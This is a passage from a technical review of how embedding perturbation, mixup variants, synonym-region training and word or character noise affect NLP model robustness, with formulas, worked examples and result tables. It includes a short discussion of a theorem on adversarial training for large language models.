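The single-step method needs two passes because the pass for the ordinary loss also produces the embedding gradient. The virtual version needs three forward passes and two backward passes for each unlabelled text.

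FreeLB's saving means that it trains on the random starting point and on every later point except the last one it computes. With *K* = 2, which Zhu and colleagues used for five of the nine tasks whose settings they list, half of the training signal comes from random noise and the other half from a single gradient step. NEFTune's scaling rule comes from FreeLB, and its noise has the same form as FreeLB's random start, with α in place of ε and no search afterwards.

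Dropout complicates the search because it switches off a different random part of the network on each pass, so each gradient step would target a slightly different model. FreeLB avoids this by keeping one dropout pattern for all *K* rounds, which scored better than drawing a new pattern each round on the three tasks where Zhu and colleagues compared the two.

They also measured how much the loss could rise near texts that all their models classified correctly. On RTE, a small sentence-pair task, the median worst-case rise was 0.00051 after ordinary training, 0.00047 after PGD training and 0.00030 after FreeLB. On MRPC, a paraphrase task, the medians were 0.0102, 0.0057 and 0.0036, in the same order. FreeLB therefore flattened the loss around a typical text, as its objective is meant to do. But the rise varied enormously between texts, and a small median does not rule out large rises for some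 of them.

### Why the radius needs a fixed scale

A perturbation radius of 0.1 is large for an embedding of length 1 but negligible for one of length 100. A model that trains its own embeddings can therefore reduce its adversarial loss without becoming more robust to changes in the text. If training multiplies every embedding by 100 and divides the next layer's weights by 100, predictions on clean text stay the same, but a shift of 0.1 has a hundredth of its former effect.

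Miyato and colleagues block this escape by normalising the embeddings:

$$\bar{v}_k = \frac{v_k - \mathrm{E}(v)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(v)}}.$$

The mean E(*v*) and variance Var(*v*) are computed over the whole vocabulary, with each word weighted by its frequency in the training data. Multiplying all the embeddings by 100 also multiplies the mean and standard deviation by 100, so the normalised vectors do not change.

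The limit on the radius prevents the search from moving an embedding so far that its original label no longer fits. A fixed limit is meaningful only if the embeddings keep a stable size, so the two safeguards should be used together.

Embeddings also differ in length within one model. In the transformer that *Traveling Words* (2023) examined, the average length was 3.96. Common words such as "for" and "in" had the shortest embeddings, and rare tokens such as "SPONSORED" had the longest. A shift of fixed size is therefore proportionally larger for common words. For this reason, *DeBERTa* (2020), which introduced a successor to BERT, normalises the word embeddings before perturbing them. It reports more stable training and better results, especially with larger models.

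FreeLB does not normalise the embeddings. It fine-tunes an already trained model, which probably gives the embeddings less opportunity to grow, though in principle they could still grow enough to make the noise negligible. Multiplicative noise of the kind Zhang and Yang used avoids this problem, since larger embeddings receive larger shifts. Freezing the embeddings also prevents them from growing. When Jain and colleagues froze them in NEFTune, the score on their main benchmark was 61.1, compared with 62.6 without freezing and 48.3 without noise, so NEFTune kept nearly all of its benefit.

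### Blending two texts

Mixup takes a weighted average of two examples and of their labels. The weight λ is usually drawn from a Beta(*a*, *a*) distribution, which produces numbers between 0 and 1. At *a* = 1, every weight is equally likely. At *a* = 0.1, about four in five weights fall below 0.1 or above 0.9, so most blends are almost entirely one text.

As Bayer and colleagues note, the method needs inputs of equal size, and texts rarely have the same number of words. Guo, Mao and Zhang (2019) offered two solutions in *Augmenting Data with Mixup for Sentence Classification*. One, wordMixup, adds vectors of zeros to the end of the shorter sentence until the lengths match, then blends the two sentences' embeddings position by position. The table shows an invented example with λ = 0.7 and two numbers per embedding.

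| Position | Text A, weight 0.7 | Text B, weight 0.3 | Blend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | great (0.8, 0.6) | dull (−0.6, 0.5) | (0.38, 0.57) |
| 2 | film (0.2, −0.4) | and (0.1, 0.1) | (0.17, −0.25) |
| 3 | padding (0, 0) | slow (−0.5, 0.3) | (−0.15, 0.09) |
| Label | positive (1, 0) | negative (0, 1) | (0.7, 0.3) |

The label (0.7, 0.3) is a soft label, one that divides its weight between classes. The loss for the blend is

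$$-0.7\,\log p_{\text{positive}} - 0.3\,\log p_{\text{negative}}.$$

The loss reaches its minimum, 0.61, when the model gives "positive" a probability of 70%. A model that gives 95% has a loss of 0.93, so training discourages overconfident predictions for points between the two examples.

Because text A is padded, the blend at the third position contains only the embedding of "slow", scaled to 30%, although the label still counts text A at 70%. The pairing of words is also arbitrary, since "great" is blended with "dull" only because both come first.

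The other version by Guo and colleagues, senMixup, avoids both problems. It runs each sentence separately through the network until a single vector of fixed length represents it, and blends those vectors just before the final layer:

$$\tilde{h} = \lambda f(X_i) + (1-\lambda) f(X_j).$$

*f* stands for all the layers up to that point. The final layer computes scores linearly before turning them into probabilities, so the blend's scores are the weighted average of the two sentences' scores. This makes senMixup easy to interpret, but the earlier layers never receive a blended input.

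Later variants don't use a single mixing weight. Nonlinear Mixup, according to *A Survey on Mixup Augmentations and Beyond* (2024), draws a separate weight for every dimension of every word and learns how to mix the labels. Instead of averaging embeddings, Kong and colleagues' DropMix finds the entries of text A's embeddings that most affect the loss, overwrites some of them with the matching entries from text B, and sets the label according to the share it replaced.

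### Blending inside the network

*MixText* (Chen, Yang and Yang, 2020) introduced TMix, which moved the blending inside BERT's twelve layers. TMix passes the two texts separately through the lower layers, averages their vectors at layer *m*, and sends the result through the remaining layers. For each batch, it picks *m* at random from layers 7, 9 and 12. Earlier research had found that these layers hold information about grammar and meaning, while layer 3 best captured surface features such as sentence length. BERT implementations pad the texts in a batch to a common length, so the tables of vectors match in size.

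TMix also replaces λ with the larger of λ and 1 − λ, so the first text always supplies at least half of the blend. For example, a draw of 0.2 becomes 0.8. This matters because the full MixText system blends labelled with unlabelled texts and treats each blend according to its first text.

MixText first estimates labels for the unlabelled texts. It paraphrases each one by translating it into German or Russian and back, then takes a weighted average of the model's predictions for the original and the paraphrases. It sharpens this average by raising each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescaling. At *T* = 0.5, an average of (0.6, 0.4) becomes (0.69, 0.31). All versions of the text share this label when TMix blends them with other texts.

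Adding noise seems to work less well in deeper layers than blending does. When Cohen and colleagues moved their adversarial noise from the embeddings to intermediate layers, accuracy fell sharply. They attribute the drop to noise at that depth creating representations that no valid sentence could produce. TMix may be able to work there because it blends two representations that real sentences produced. The two studies used different methods and tests, though, so this comparison is only suggestive.

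### DoubleMix and Noisy Feature Mixup

Mixup's soft labels are a guess, since a 70/30 blend of two reviews need not deserve a 70/30 label. Chen, Han and colleagues (2022), in *DoubleMix*, avoid the guess by blending each text only with altered copies of itself:

1. Make several copies of the text by translating it into another language and back, replacing synonyms, or adding Gaussian noise.
2. Run the original and the copies through the network up to a randomly chosen layer.
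3. Average the copies' vectors, with random weights that add up to one.
4. Blend this average with the original, giving the original a weight of at least one half.
5. Send the blend through the remaining layers to get a prediction.

If two copies have weights of 0.6 and 0.4 and the original then gets a weight of 0.7, the final mixture is 70% original, 18% first copy and 12% second copy. With two copies, the possible blends fill part of a triangle around the original, whereas mixup produces only points on the line between two examples.

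DoubleMix does not ask the blend to match the label directly. Its loss has two parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}(y \mid x) + \gamma\, \mathrm{JSD}\big(p_{\text{mix}},\, p_{\text{orig}}\big).$$

The first part is the usual loss on the unaltered text. The second, weighted by γ, penalises any difference between the predictions for the blend and for the original, measured by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of the KL divergence. The method still assumes that the edited copies keep their meaning, so a bad synonym can do harm, but the original's large share of the blend limits the damage. DoubleMix combines the discrete and continuous approaches, because it creates copies through discrete edits and then uses them in a continuous blend.

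Lim, Erichson and colleagues (2021), in *Noisy Feature Mixup*, combined blending with random noise. At a randomly chosen layer, the method blends two examples and their labels as usual, and then perturbs the blended vector:

$$\tilde{h} = (1 + \sigma_{\text{mult}}\, \xi_{\text{mult}}) \odot \big(\lambda h_i + (1-\lambda) h_j\big) + \sigma_{\text{add}}\, \xi_{\text{add}}.$$

The two ξ terms are random vectors, and the two σ values set the strength of the multiplicative and additive noise. For the first blended vector in the earlier table, (0.38, 0.57), multiplicative noise that changes the entries by +10% and −10% and additive noise of (0.02, −0.01) give (0.438, 0.503). The noise spreads blended points from the line between two examples into a band around it. With both σ values at zero, the method becomes mixup at a random layer. Lim and colleagues tested it on images, so their results are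 not evidence about text.

### Vectors that match no text

LLaMA-2, one of the language models in the NEFTune experiments, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, each a point in a space of thousands of dimensions. Almost any shift moves an embedding to a point that belongs to no token, but a program can still round it to the nearest one. Jain and colleagues did this for 5,200 training texts and found that no tokens changed at the noise levels they used in training, though some changed once α reached 25. When they perturbed every token in the vocabulary separately, a few ended up nearest to a different token, but never more than 0.4%. NEFTune's noise therefore almost always leaves an embedding closer to its own token than to any other.

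Adversarial shifts can move an embedding further, so that its nearest token is no longer the original word. *Learning to Perturb Word Embeddings for Out-of-distribution QA* (2021) applied the same kind of test to a question-answering model and found this for about 20% of the adversarially perturbed words. The new nearest token may not make sense in the sentence, and the model trained on the shifted vector rather than on that token.

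Blends deeper in the network don't correspond to any obvious text either. Lee, Lee and Yu (2021) report in *Out-of-manifold Regularization in Contextual Embedding Space for Text Classification* that the vectors BERT computes from real words occupy a thin part of the available space, with a third of the dimensions accounting for 80% of the variation. A straight line between two such vectors can leave that region. Their training method, OoMMix, makes use of this. One small network sets the blending weight, and a second learns to distinguish blends from real text. Both are trained to make that distinction easy, which pushes the blends into parts of the space that words cannot reach.

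Some methods produce mixed text instead of mixed vectors. According to Kong and colleagues, SeqMix blends embeddings and then replaces each blended embedding with the closest token. SSMix edits the text directly, replacing the least influential words of one example with the most influential words of another. In one illustration, "bad" from a negative review replaces "is" in "Food in this restaurant is delicious", giving "Food in this restaurant bad delicious". Since one word in six is new, the label becomes 83% positive and 17% negative. A reader can see that both the sentence and its label are doubtful, which would not be possible with hidden vectors.

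Cohen and colleagues say that noise at the embedding layer can be interpreted as realistic edits, such as swapping two words or deleting a character, but their own settings make this hard to take literally. The best radius they found lets each number in an embedding change by at most 0.0001. In a model with 768 numbers per embedding, the whole embedding moves by at most 0.003, less than a thousandth of the average embedding length in *Traveling Words*. A shift that small is very unlikely to turn one word into another, so any protection it gives against edited text must come from a broader change in how the model responds to its input.

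## Why might perturbing embeddings protect against changes to words?

Replacing a word moves the embedding at its position from one fixed point to another. If training has made the loss nearly flat around the first point, the loss may still be low at the second, even if the model never saw the new word in that sentence.

### A word swap as a step in embedding space

Suppose a swap replaces a word whose embedding is *v* with a word whose embedding is *v′*. The text's embeddings *X* then change by Δ, which equals *v′* − *v* in that word's row and zero everywhere else. If *g* is the gradient of the loss at *X*, then for a short step

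$$\ell(X+\Delta) - \ell(X) \;\approx\; g\cdot\Delta \;\le\; \lVert g\rVert\,\lVert\Delta\rVert .$$

The loss therefore rises by at most the gradient's length times the distance moved, and it rises by that much only if the swap moves the embedding in the direction of the gradient. Suppose the gradient is (3, 4), which has length 5, and a swap moves the embedding by (0.2, −0.1), a distance of 0.22. The bound is 1.1, but the first-order rise is 3 × 0.2 − 4 × 0.1 = 0.2. When an attacker changes several words, the distances combine as in Pythagoras's theorem, so four swaps of length 0.5 make a total step of 1.0.

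A defender can shrink either factor, by making the gradient smaller or by moving the embeddings of interchangeable words closer together. Most embedding-space methods make the gradient smaller.

The approximation becomes a strict bound if ‖*g*‖ is the largest gradient norm anywhere on the straight line between the two points. Keeping this maximum small is a much stronger requirement, because training within a small radius controls the gradient only near the start of the line.

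### What each kind of noise penalises

Worst-case noise of length ε points along the gradient, so to first order

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon} \ell(X+\delta) \;\approx\; \ell(X) + \epsilon\,\lVert g\rVert .$$

Adversarial training on embeddings thus penalizes the gradient's length, which also appears in the bound for word swaps. This is the simplest reason to expect some protection against them.

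With random Gaussian noise the first-order term averages out, because a shift and its opposite are equally likely. The second-order term remains:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\ell(X+\delta) \;\approx\; \ell(X) + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\mathrm{Tr}(H).$$

*H* is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and its trace Tr(*H*) is the sum of the curvature along every axis. Bishop showed how this curvature penalty relates to slopes. For the squared error (*f* − *y*)², the trace is 2‖∇*f*‖² plus a term proportional to the error *f* − *y*. When the model fits its data well, that term is close to zero and the penalty is approximately σ²‖∇*f*‖². For a linear model, this is the penalty on squared weights that Hanselle and colleagues derived.

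Random noise flattens the loss much less than adversarial search does. For noise of total length ε spread over *n* numbers, the penalty is ε²/2 times the *average* curvature. In a film review with 61,000 embedding numbers, a single sharply curved direction contributes only 1/61,000 of its curvature to that average.

Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *How Does Mixup Help With Robustness and Generalization?*, derive the worst case to second order for logistic regression, a linear model that outputs a probability *p*. With weights θ and a label *y* of 0 or 1, the loss becomes

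$$\ell + \epsilon\,|p-y|\,\lVert\theta\rVert + \frac{\epsilon^2}{2}\,p(1-p)\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2 .$$

If a model gives the correct label a probability of 90%, its loss before perturbation is 0.105. With weights of length 5 and ε = 0.1, the formula adds 0.050 and 0.011 to give 0.167. The exact worst-case loss is 0.168, so the approximation is accurate for a perturbation of this size.

### Where the bound breaks down

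Replacing a word probably moves its embedding much further than the radii used in training. Two embeddings of equal length *L* and cosine similarity *c* are *L*√(2 − 2*c*) apart. At the average length of 3.96 in the transformer that *Traveling Words* examined, even two words with a similarity of 0.8 would be 2.5 apart. In *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions*, Dong, Ji and colleagues (2021) tried radii from 0.1 to 1 on normalised word vectors. Embedding scales differ between models, so this comparison is rough. The rounding test on NEFTune's noise doesn't show how far apart words are, because a random shift has almost no component towards any particular neighbour. It can therefore be longer than the gap between two tokens and still round back to the original.

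Insertions and deletions are worse than substitutions because they shift every later word. Deleting "not" from "the film was not very good" moves "very" to the fourth position and "good" to the fifth, so every later row of the embedding table changes. If a deletion near the start of a 240-word review moves each later row by 2.5, the total distance is about 39. The bound then permits almost any change in the loss, even though the model may handle the missing word well. A typo that splits a word into extra tokens also shifts the later positions.

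A ball around a word's embedding also has the wrong shape, because it extends equally in all directions, including towards words with the opposite meaning, and some synonyms lie outside it.

### Measuring which shift matches which edit

Li, Ren and colleagues (2023), in *PerturbScore*, approached the mismatch experimentally. They asked how large an embedding shift must be to disturb a model as much as a given text edit does. They used film reviews from the IMDB dataset and short items from AG's News, which a classifier sorts into four topics. For each edited text, the procedure runs as follows:

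1. Measure how far the edit moves the model's output, relative to the size of the outputs before and after.
2. Set a radius ε, starting from zero, and use up to 15 steps of projected gradient descent to look for a harmful shift within it.
3. If some shift moves the output by the same amount as the edit, to within 0.005, record ε as the match.
4. Otherwise raise ε by 0.01 and try again. Discard the text if the effect jumps well past the target.

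Li and colleagues replaced up to 30 words in a review and up to 15 in a news item, using either random words or TextFooler's substitutes. They tested an ordinary BERT classifier and one trained with FreeLB, and discarded 8% to 25% of the texts, depending on the setting. The table gives the share of the remaining edits with a matching radius of 0.2 or less, calculated from Li and colleagues' counts.

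| Dataset and edits | Ordinary BERT | BERT trained with FreeLB |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB, random words | 90% | 77% |
| IMDB, TextFooler | 55% | 42% |
| AG's News, random words | 86% | 30% |
| AG's News, TextFooler | 52% | 20% |

These radii limit the total shift across the text, not the shift of each word. Replacing a dozen words almost certainly moves the embeddings much further than 0.2, but mostly in directions that do little harm to the model's predictions. A small ball around the original embeddings can therefore include shifts as damaging as real edits, even if the edited texts all lie outside it. This partly answers the objection that word swaps move embeddings too far for small perturbations to protect against them.

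Li and colleagues found that FreeLB models withstood both embedding shifts and changed words better than ordinary models, so some protection does carry over. But a model that resists the short shift does not necessarily resist the edit. If FreeLB had reduced sensitivity to both by the same factor, the matching radii would have stayed about the same, but they grew in every row. This suggests that FreeLB reduces sensitivity to embedding shifts more than sensitivity to changed words.

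They also checked whether simpler measures of an edit's size predict the matching radius. In one news item about Apple recalling laptop batteries, five TextFooler substitutions changed the predicted topic from "Sci/Tech" to "Business", while five random ones left it at "Sci/Tech" with 90% confidence. Edit distance, the number of words replaced, is five in both cases. Across all settings, its Kendall correlation with the matching radius was between 0.44 and 0.52. Ignoring ties, a Kendall correlation of 0.5 means that the two rankings put 75% of pairs in the same order.

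A BERT-style network trained to predict the radius did better, with correlations between 0.70 and 0.83. Its input is the original text with each replacement in brackets after the word it replaces. It transferred poorly between datasets. When trained on random edits to AG's News, it reached a correlation of 0.476 on IMDB, slightly below the 0.489 of plain edit distance. Training on both datasets together raised the correlation to 0.756 on the combined test.

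Li and colleagues conclude that discrete and continuous perturbations can be connected, and that adversarial training on embeddings works because it narrows the gap between them. The evidence for the second claim is weak, because it rests largely on the scorer predicting radii better for FreeLB models, which it did in three of the four settings. Since the procedure picks each radius to reproduce the edit's effect on the output, the scorer's accuracy mainly shows that this effect can be predicted from the text. They acknowledge that having a similar effect does not make the two kinds of perturbation the same in nature.

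### Regions built from synonyms

Another response to the mismatch is to replace the ball with a region that fits the words an attacker may use. Dong and colleagues want this region to contain every permitted synonym, to contain as little else as possible, and to be continuous and convex so that a gradient search works inside it. The smallest region that qualifies is the convex hull of the synonyms' embeddings, meaning all their weighted averages:

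$$\hat v = \sum_{j} w_j\, v_j, \qquad w_j \ge 0, \qquad \sum_j w_j = 1 .$$

As an invented example, suppose "good" lies at (1.0, 0.5), "great" at (1.4, 0.5) and "fine" at (1.0, 0.9). Their convex hull is a triangle with an area of 0.08. The smallest upright box around the three points has an area of 0.16, and a ball centred on "good" that reaches both synonyms has an area of 0.50. With hundreds of dimensions instead of two, the box and the ball can exceed the hull by a much larger factor.

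Their method, ASCC (Adversarial Sparse Convex Combination), searches for the weights that do the most damage. Most weighted averages match no real word, so the search also pays a penalty for spreading the weight:

$$\mathcal{H}(w) = -\sum_j w_j \log w_j .$$

This entropy is zero when a single word has all the weight, so the penalty pushes the search towards actual substitutions. The model then trains on the original text, with a second loss term that pulls its prediction at the worst point towards its prediction for the original. Under the PWWS synonym attack, a small convolutional network classified 61.6% of reviews correctly without the entropy penalty and 75.7% with the penalty at its usual strength.

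The next table shows results on IMDB for an LSTM, an older type of network that processes a text one word at a time. The attack is a genetic algorithm, which produces successive generations of altered reviews and keeps the most damaging ones.

| Training method | Region or words searched | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under genetic attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 88.5% | 1.0% |
| Ball | All points within ε | 84.6% | 20.1% |
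| Box | Smallest box around the synonyms | 76.8% | 64.7% |
| First-order word search | Individual synonyms, chosen by gradient | 83.2% | 72.5% |
| ASCC | Convex hull of the synonyms | 82.5% | 79.0% |

Perturbing embeddings within a ball worked poorly even at the best radius tried. The fourth method uses the first-order formula to choose real synonyms, and it came within seven points of ASCC without training on any intermediate point. Training on the right words therefore seems to matter more than training on the points between them. The attack on ASCC also used the same synonym lists as its training, which is the most favourable case for it. On BERT, ASCC raised accuracy under attack from 16.4% to 70.2% but cut clean accuracy from 92.2% to 77.5%.

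Besides the shape of the region, ASCC differs from the ball in which embeddings it updates. It builds its worst point from the synonyms' embeddings, so each update adjusts all of them, whereas a shift within the ball does not involve them. Dong and colleagues tested the resulting word vectors separately by freezing them in a new LSTM and training it in the ordinary way. This LSTM scored 73.4% under attack, compared with 7.9% for one using GloVe, a public set of word vectors, so much of the protection lies in the vectors themselves. A plausible explanation is that ASCC moves synonyms closer together, which would shrink the distance in the first-order bound as well as the gradient.

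Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks in NLP via Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble*, also use the convex hull, but start from random points in it. They draw the weights from a Dirichlet distribution,

$$(w_1,\dots,w_m) \sim \mathrm{Dir}(\alpha_1,\dots,\alpha_m).$$

When the α values are close to zero, nearly all the weight falls on one word, as in ordinary synonym replacement, and when the α values are very large, the point is close to the average of all the synonyms. A gradient search then moves from the random point to a more harmful one, and training includes every point along the way.

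The training region also includes synonyms of synonyms, because the finished system predicts by sampling 16 points around each word it receives and combining the results. If an attacker has already replaced "good" with "fine", the system samples around "fine", and some of those points lie outside the original hull of "good". Leaving out the wider region lowered accuracy under the genetic attack on IMDB by 45 percentage points, from 75.4%. Leaving out the gradient search lowered it by 34.6 points.

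On an LSTM, the full method scored 77.2% under the genetic attack, while replacing words with random synonyms during training and testing scored 8.1%. Zhou and colleagues take this as evidence that a model should work throughout the hull, not only at its corners. But the random baseline also lacked the gradient search and the wider region, so the 69-point gap overstates the effect of blending alone.

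Both methods apply only to swaps from a prepared list, and there is no particular reason to expect them to protect against typos, insertions or deletions. A synonym that splits into a different number of tokens also does not fit the formula without further work.

### Word noise as smoothing

Discrete noise has a separate theory that doesn't rely on distances between embeddings. *Data Noising as Smoothing in Neural Network Language Models* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2017) starts from the older practice of predicting the next word by counting. If "lost passport" never occurs in the training text, raw counts give "passport" a probability of zero after "lost". Smoothing fixes this by mixing in the overall frequency of "passport".

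Random word replacement produces the same mixture. Suppose the program replaces the previous word with probability γ, drawing the replacement according to how common each word is. Of the pairs that now begin with "lost", a share 1 − γ are original. The rest begin with "lost" by accident, so the word that follows has nothing to do with it. The expected counts therefore give

$$p_\gamma(x_t \mid x_{t-1}) = (1-\gamma)\,p(x_t \mid x_{t-1}) + \gamma\, p(x_t).$$

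If "passport" makes up 0.1% of all words and γ is 0.2, its probability after "lost" rises from zero to 0.02%.

Replacing words with a blank has a similar effect. If a model predicts from two earlier words and each is blanked with probability γ = 0.1, it receives both words 81% of the time, only the first 9% of the time, only the second 9%, and neither 1%. It must therefore learn to predict from whatever context remains. This is a direct reason to expect robustness to accidental damage, since a garbled word removes one piece of evidence and the model has been trained to use the others.

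The link also suggested better noise. Kneser–Ney smoothing, a refined counting method, trusts common word pairs and falls back on general frequencies mainly for rare ones. Xie and colleagues copied this by setting the replacement rate for a word *x* to

$$\gamma(x) = \gamma_0\,\frac{\text{number of different words that follow } x}{\text{number of times } x \text{ occurs}} .$$

A word that occurs 1,000 times with 50 different successors is replaced at a twentieth of the full rate γ₀. The replacements favour words that appear after many different words over words like "Francisco", which is common only because it follows "San". On a standard corpus of news text, this noise lowered a large model's perplexity from 77.5 to 73.4, while simple replacement lowered it to 76.1. Perplexity measures a model's uncertainty about the next word, roughly as a number of equally likely options, so lower is better.

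The counting argument is exact only for counting models. To see whether neural networks behave the same way, Xie and colleagues took models with almost the same overall perplexity and compared them on word pairs that never occurred in training. Perplexity on the second word was 2,881 without word noise, 2,760 with blanks and 2,612 with random replacement. The improvement is modest but occurs where the theory predicts. Because the test text was unaltered, the experiment is evidence about unfamiliar combinations of correct words and does not measure robustness to typos or attacks.

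*Variational Smoothing in Recurrent Neural Network Language Models* (2019) later derived the same word noise from a Bayesian model that treats the network's parameters as uncertain. The derivation connects the noise to dropout and yields a penalty on squared weights whose strength depends on the data. Random changes to words and to vectors can therefore both act as weight penalties, even though they enter the model at different points.

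### Mixup as a penalty shaped by the data

Mixup can be rewritten as a perturbation, because

$$\lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)x_j = x_i + (1-\lambda)(x_j - x_i).$$

Mixup's blended input is the first example plus a step towards the second. The mixed label can also be replaced with an ordinary one, because under cross-entropy a label that is 70% positive gives the same average loss as using "positive" 70% of the time and "negative" the rest. Zhang and colleagues use this to show that mixup is equivalent to moving an input towards other training examples while keeping its label, with an adjusted distribution for the mixing weight λ.

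Expanding the mixup loss to second order then gives the ordinary loss plus three terms, which involve the model's slope towards the average example, its squared slope towards the other examples, and its curvature in those directions. Unlike Gaussian noise, which perturbs embeddings equally in every direction, mixup perturbs them mostly in directions in which the data vary.

For logistic regression, and under the condition that the model already classifies its training data correctly, the approximate mixup loss is at least as large as the approximate adversarial loss for a certain radius. Lowering the first therefore limits the second. The radius is

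$$\epsilon_{\text{mix}} = R \times \mathbb{E}[1-\lambda] \times (\text{length of the shortest input}),$$

where *R* is the smallest absolute cosine between any input and the model's gradient, and the average uses the adjusted distribution. In a small network that Zhang and colleagues trained on synthetic data, *R* rose from 0.00002 to 0.061. If every original mixing weight is equally likely, the average of 1 − λ is one third, so the protected radius is about 2% of the shortest input's length. That is a worst-case figure, and for several inputs the cosine was above 0.8.

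Zhang and colleagues therefore claim protection only against small attacks, typically those that take a single gradient step. They extend the proof to networks built from piecewise linear operations, a class that excludes transformers. The theory also doesn't cover replacing one word with another. *A Survey on Mixup Augmentations and Beyond* reports that mixup models often get worse after very long training, so the benefit may also fade. One explanation is that the models first learn clean features and later fit the errors in the mixed labels.

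### A theorem about large language models

Developers also train large language models on shifted embeddings to make them refuse harmful requests, although attackers can only type text. Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, give the first theoretical account of why this might work. In their simplified task, the prompt contains *N* solved examples of a linear regression problem and one unsolved case. A transformer with linear attention has to work out the rule from the examples and predict the missing answer.

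During training, an adversary may shift the embedding of each solved example by up to ε. At test time, a different adversary changes the last *M* examples by up to ρ each before the model embeds them. The robust risk $\mathcal{R}_{\rho,M}$ is half the expected squared error under this second attack. For the trained model, the theorem states that

$$\mathcal{R}_{\rho,M} \;\le\; \mathcal{O}\!\left(\frac{(1+M\rho^2/N^2)\,\sum_{i=1}^{d}\sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4+\epsilon^4}\right) + \mathcal{O}(1).$$

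The σᵢ are the singular values of the embedding matrix, the factors by which it stretches or shrinks its inputs along different directions. The 𝒪 notation omits constants. The bound falls as ε grows, so a larger shift during training gives a better guarantee against changes to the input itself. The bound is also lower when no singular value is very large and the smallest is not close to zero. Fu and Wang used this to design a training method that penalises uneven singular values.

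The size of the effect depends heavily on the scale of ε. If every singular value is 1 and the hidden constants are ignored, raising ε from 0 to 1 halves the fraction. Under the same assumptions, raising it from 0 to 0.05, the radius used in the experiments, lowers the fraction by less than 0.001%.

The constant term is a more serious limitation. In the proof, it equals the average squared size of the correct answer. A model that always answers zero has a risk of half that amount, so the theorem never guarantees that the trained model is better than one that ignores its input. In the formula for the trained model, predictions also shrink towards zero as ε grows, so the model becomes hard to manipulate partly because it responds less to every input.

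An upper bound can also fall while the true risk stays the same or rises. The original adversarial loss was too difficult to solve, so the proof uses a surrogate, a simpler loss that is always at least as large. The test-time attack also moves inputs continuously, whereas swapping words is a discrete change. Fu and Wang argue that the analogy with text still holds, since looking up a token amounts to multiplying the embedding matrix by a list with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. Any two different lists of this kind are √2 apart, so a test radius of √2 would cover every token swap. But the theorem assumes inputs from a Gaussian distribution, which practically never produces such lists.

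The most testable prediction is that robustness improves with the training radius ε. Fu and Wang kept ε at 0.05 in all their experiments on real language models, so they did not test it.

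## Which approach protects better against typos and other accidental noise?

Training on misspelt text appears to protect a model against typos better than perturbing its embeddings does, although few experiments compare the two directly. Much of the difference arises because a typo can make the tokenizer replace one familiar token with several unrelated ones, which a small shift in an embedding doesn't imitate.

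### One wrong letter, several new tokens

Suppose a byte pair tokenizer has learned to build the single token "card" by merging "c" with "a" and "r" with "d", and then "ca" with "rd". If someone hits a neighbouring key and types "czrd", the tokenizer can't form "ca", so it can't form "card" either, and it outputs "c", "z" and "rd". Changing the original token sequence into this one takes three edits (one replacement and two insertions), while deleting the word takes only one.

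Tao and colleagues measured this token edit distance for five tokenizer families. Replacing 10% of the characters changed the token sequence by 66% to 86% of its length, while dropping 10% of the words changed it by 9% to 11%. Character noise changed the tokens six to ten times as much as word dropping at this rate, and about four times as much at higher rates.

Those ratios partly reflect how the study counts noise. At a rate of 10%, a five-letter word has a 10% chance of being dropped but a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵) of containing at least one wrong character. For a single edit, the gap is only about two- or threefold. Token counts don't explain everything either, because when the two kinds of noise disturbed the same number of tokens, word edits moved a sentence's vector about three times as far. This is probably because a misspelt word, unlike a missing one, still carries clues to its meaning.

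Tao and colleagues tested nine sentence encoders, which turn a whole text into one vector so that a program can compare or search texts, and 18 language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They scored the encoders by how well the similarity of their vectors matched human ratings of sentence pairs. The encoders kept 87% to 89% of their score on clean text when a tenth of the words were missing, but only 51% to 63% when a tenth of the characters were wrong. On queries to a scientific search benchmark, the encoders kept 92% to 97% of their retrieval quality after word deletion and 56% to 77% after character noise.

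Missing words reduce performance by similar amounts across encoders, so an engineer can predict the drop for a new encoder from the drops in others. Character noise affects each model differently, largely because tokenizers split damaged words differently, so the engineer has to test the new model itself.

### What training on noisy text achieves

Tao and colleagues measured how far noise shifted language models' next-token probabilities, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which has a maximum of 0.69. They then trained the upper layers of several models further on noisy text and measured again at a noise rate of 10%.

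| Further training | Divergence under character noise | Divergence under word noise |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.17 |
| On character noise | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| On word noise | 0.17 | 0.15 |

Training on character noise and training on word noise each nearly halved the divergence under character noise. Neither changed it much under word noise, where it was already low. Surprisingly, training with deleted words helped against wrong characters as much as training with wrong characters did. The averages may hide a difference between the two methods, since they cover nine models for character training and six for word training. Tao and colleagues list no run with the same amount of further training on clean text, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the noise.

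Steadier output isn't necessarily more accurate. The next table gives accuracy for two sizes of Qwen, a family of open language models, after fine-tuning with and without character noise. The tasks are classifying news by topic (AG News) and judging whether a sentence from a film review is positive (SST-2).

| Model and task | Training text | Clean | 10% noise | 20% noise | 30% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
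| 7 billion parameters, SST-2 | Clean | 91% | 83% | 71% | 55% |
| | Noisy | 91% | 88% | 77% | 74% |
| 7 billion parameters, AG News | Clean | 76% | 76% | 76% | 61% |
| | Noisy | 72% | 73% | 71% | 66% |
| 1.5 billion parameters, SST-2 | Clean | 90% | 79% | 71% | 57% |
| | Noisy | 87% | 77% | 68% | 62% |
| 1.5 billion parameters, AG News | Clean | 67% | 67% | 62% | 46% |
| | Noisy | 68% | 69% | 67% | 59% |

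Noise training worked best for the larger model on SST-2, raising its accuracy by 5, 6 and 19 points at noise rates of 10%, 20% and 30% without lowering its accuracy on clean text. In two of the other three cases, it improved accuracy only at the 30% rate and lowered it on clean text and at the 10% and 20% rates. At a 30% rate, about 83% of five-letter words contain an error, which is far more than ordinary typing produces.

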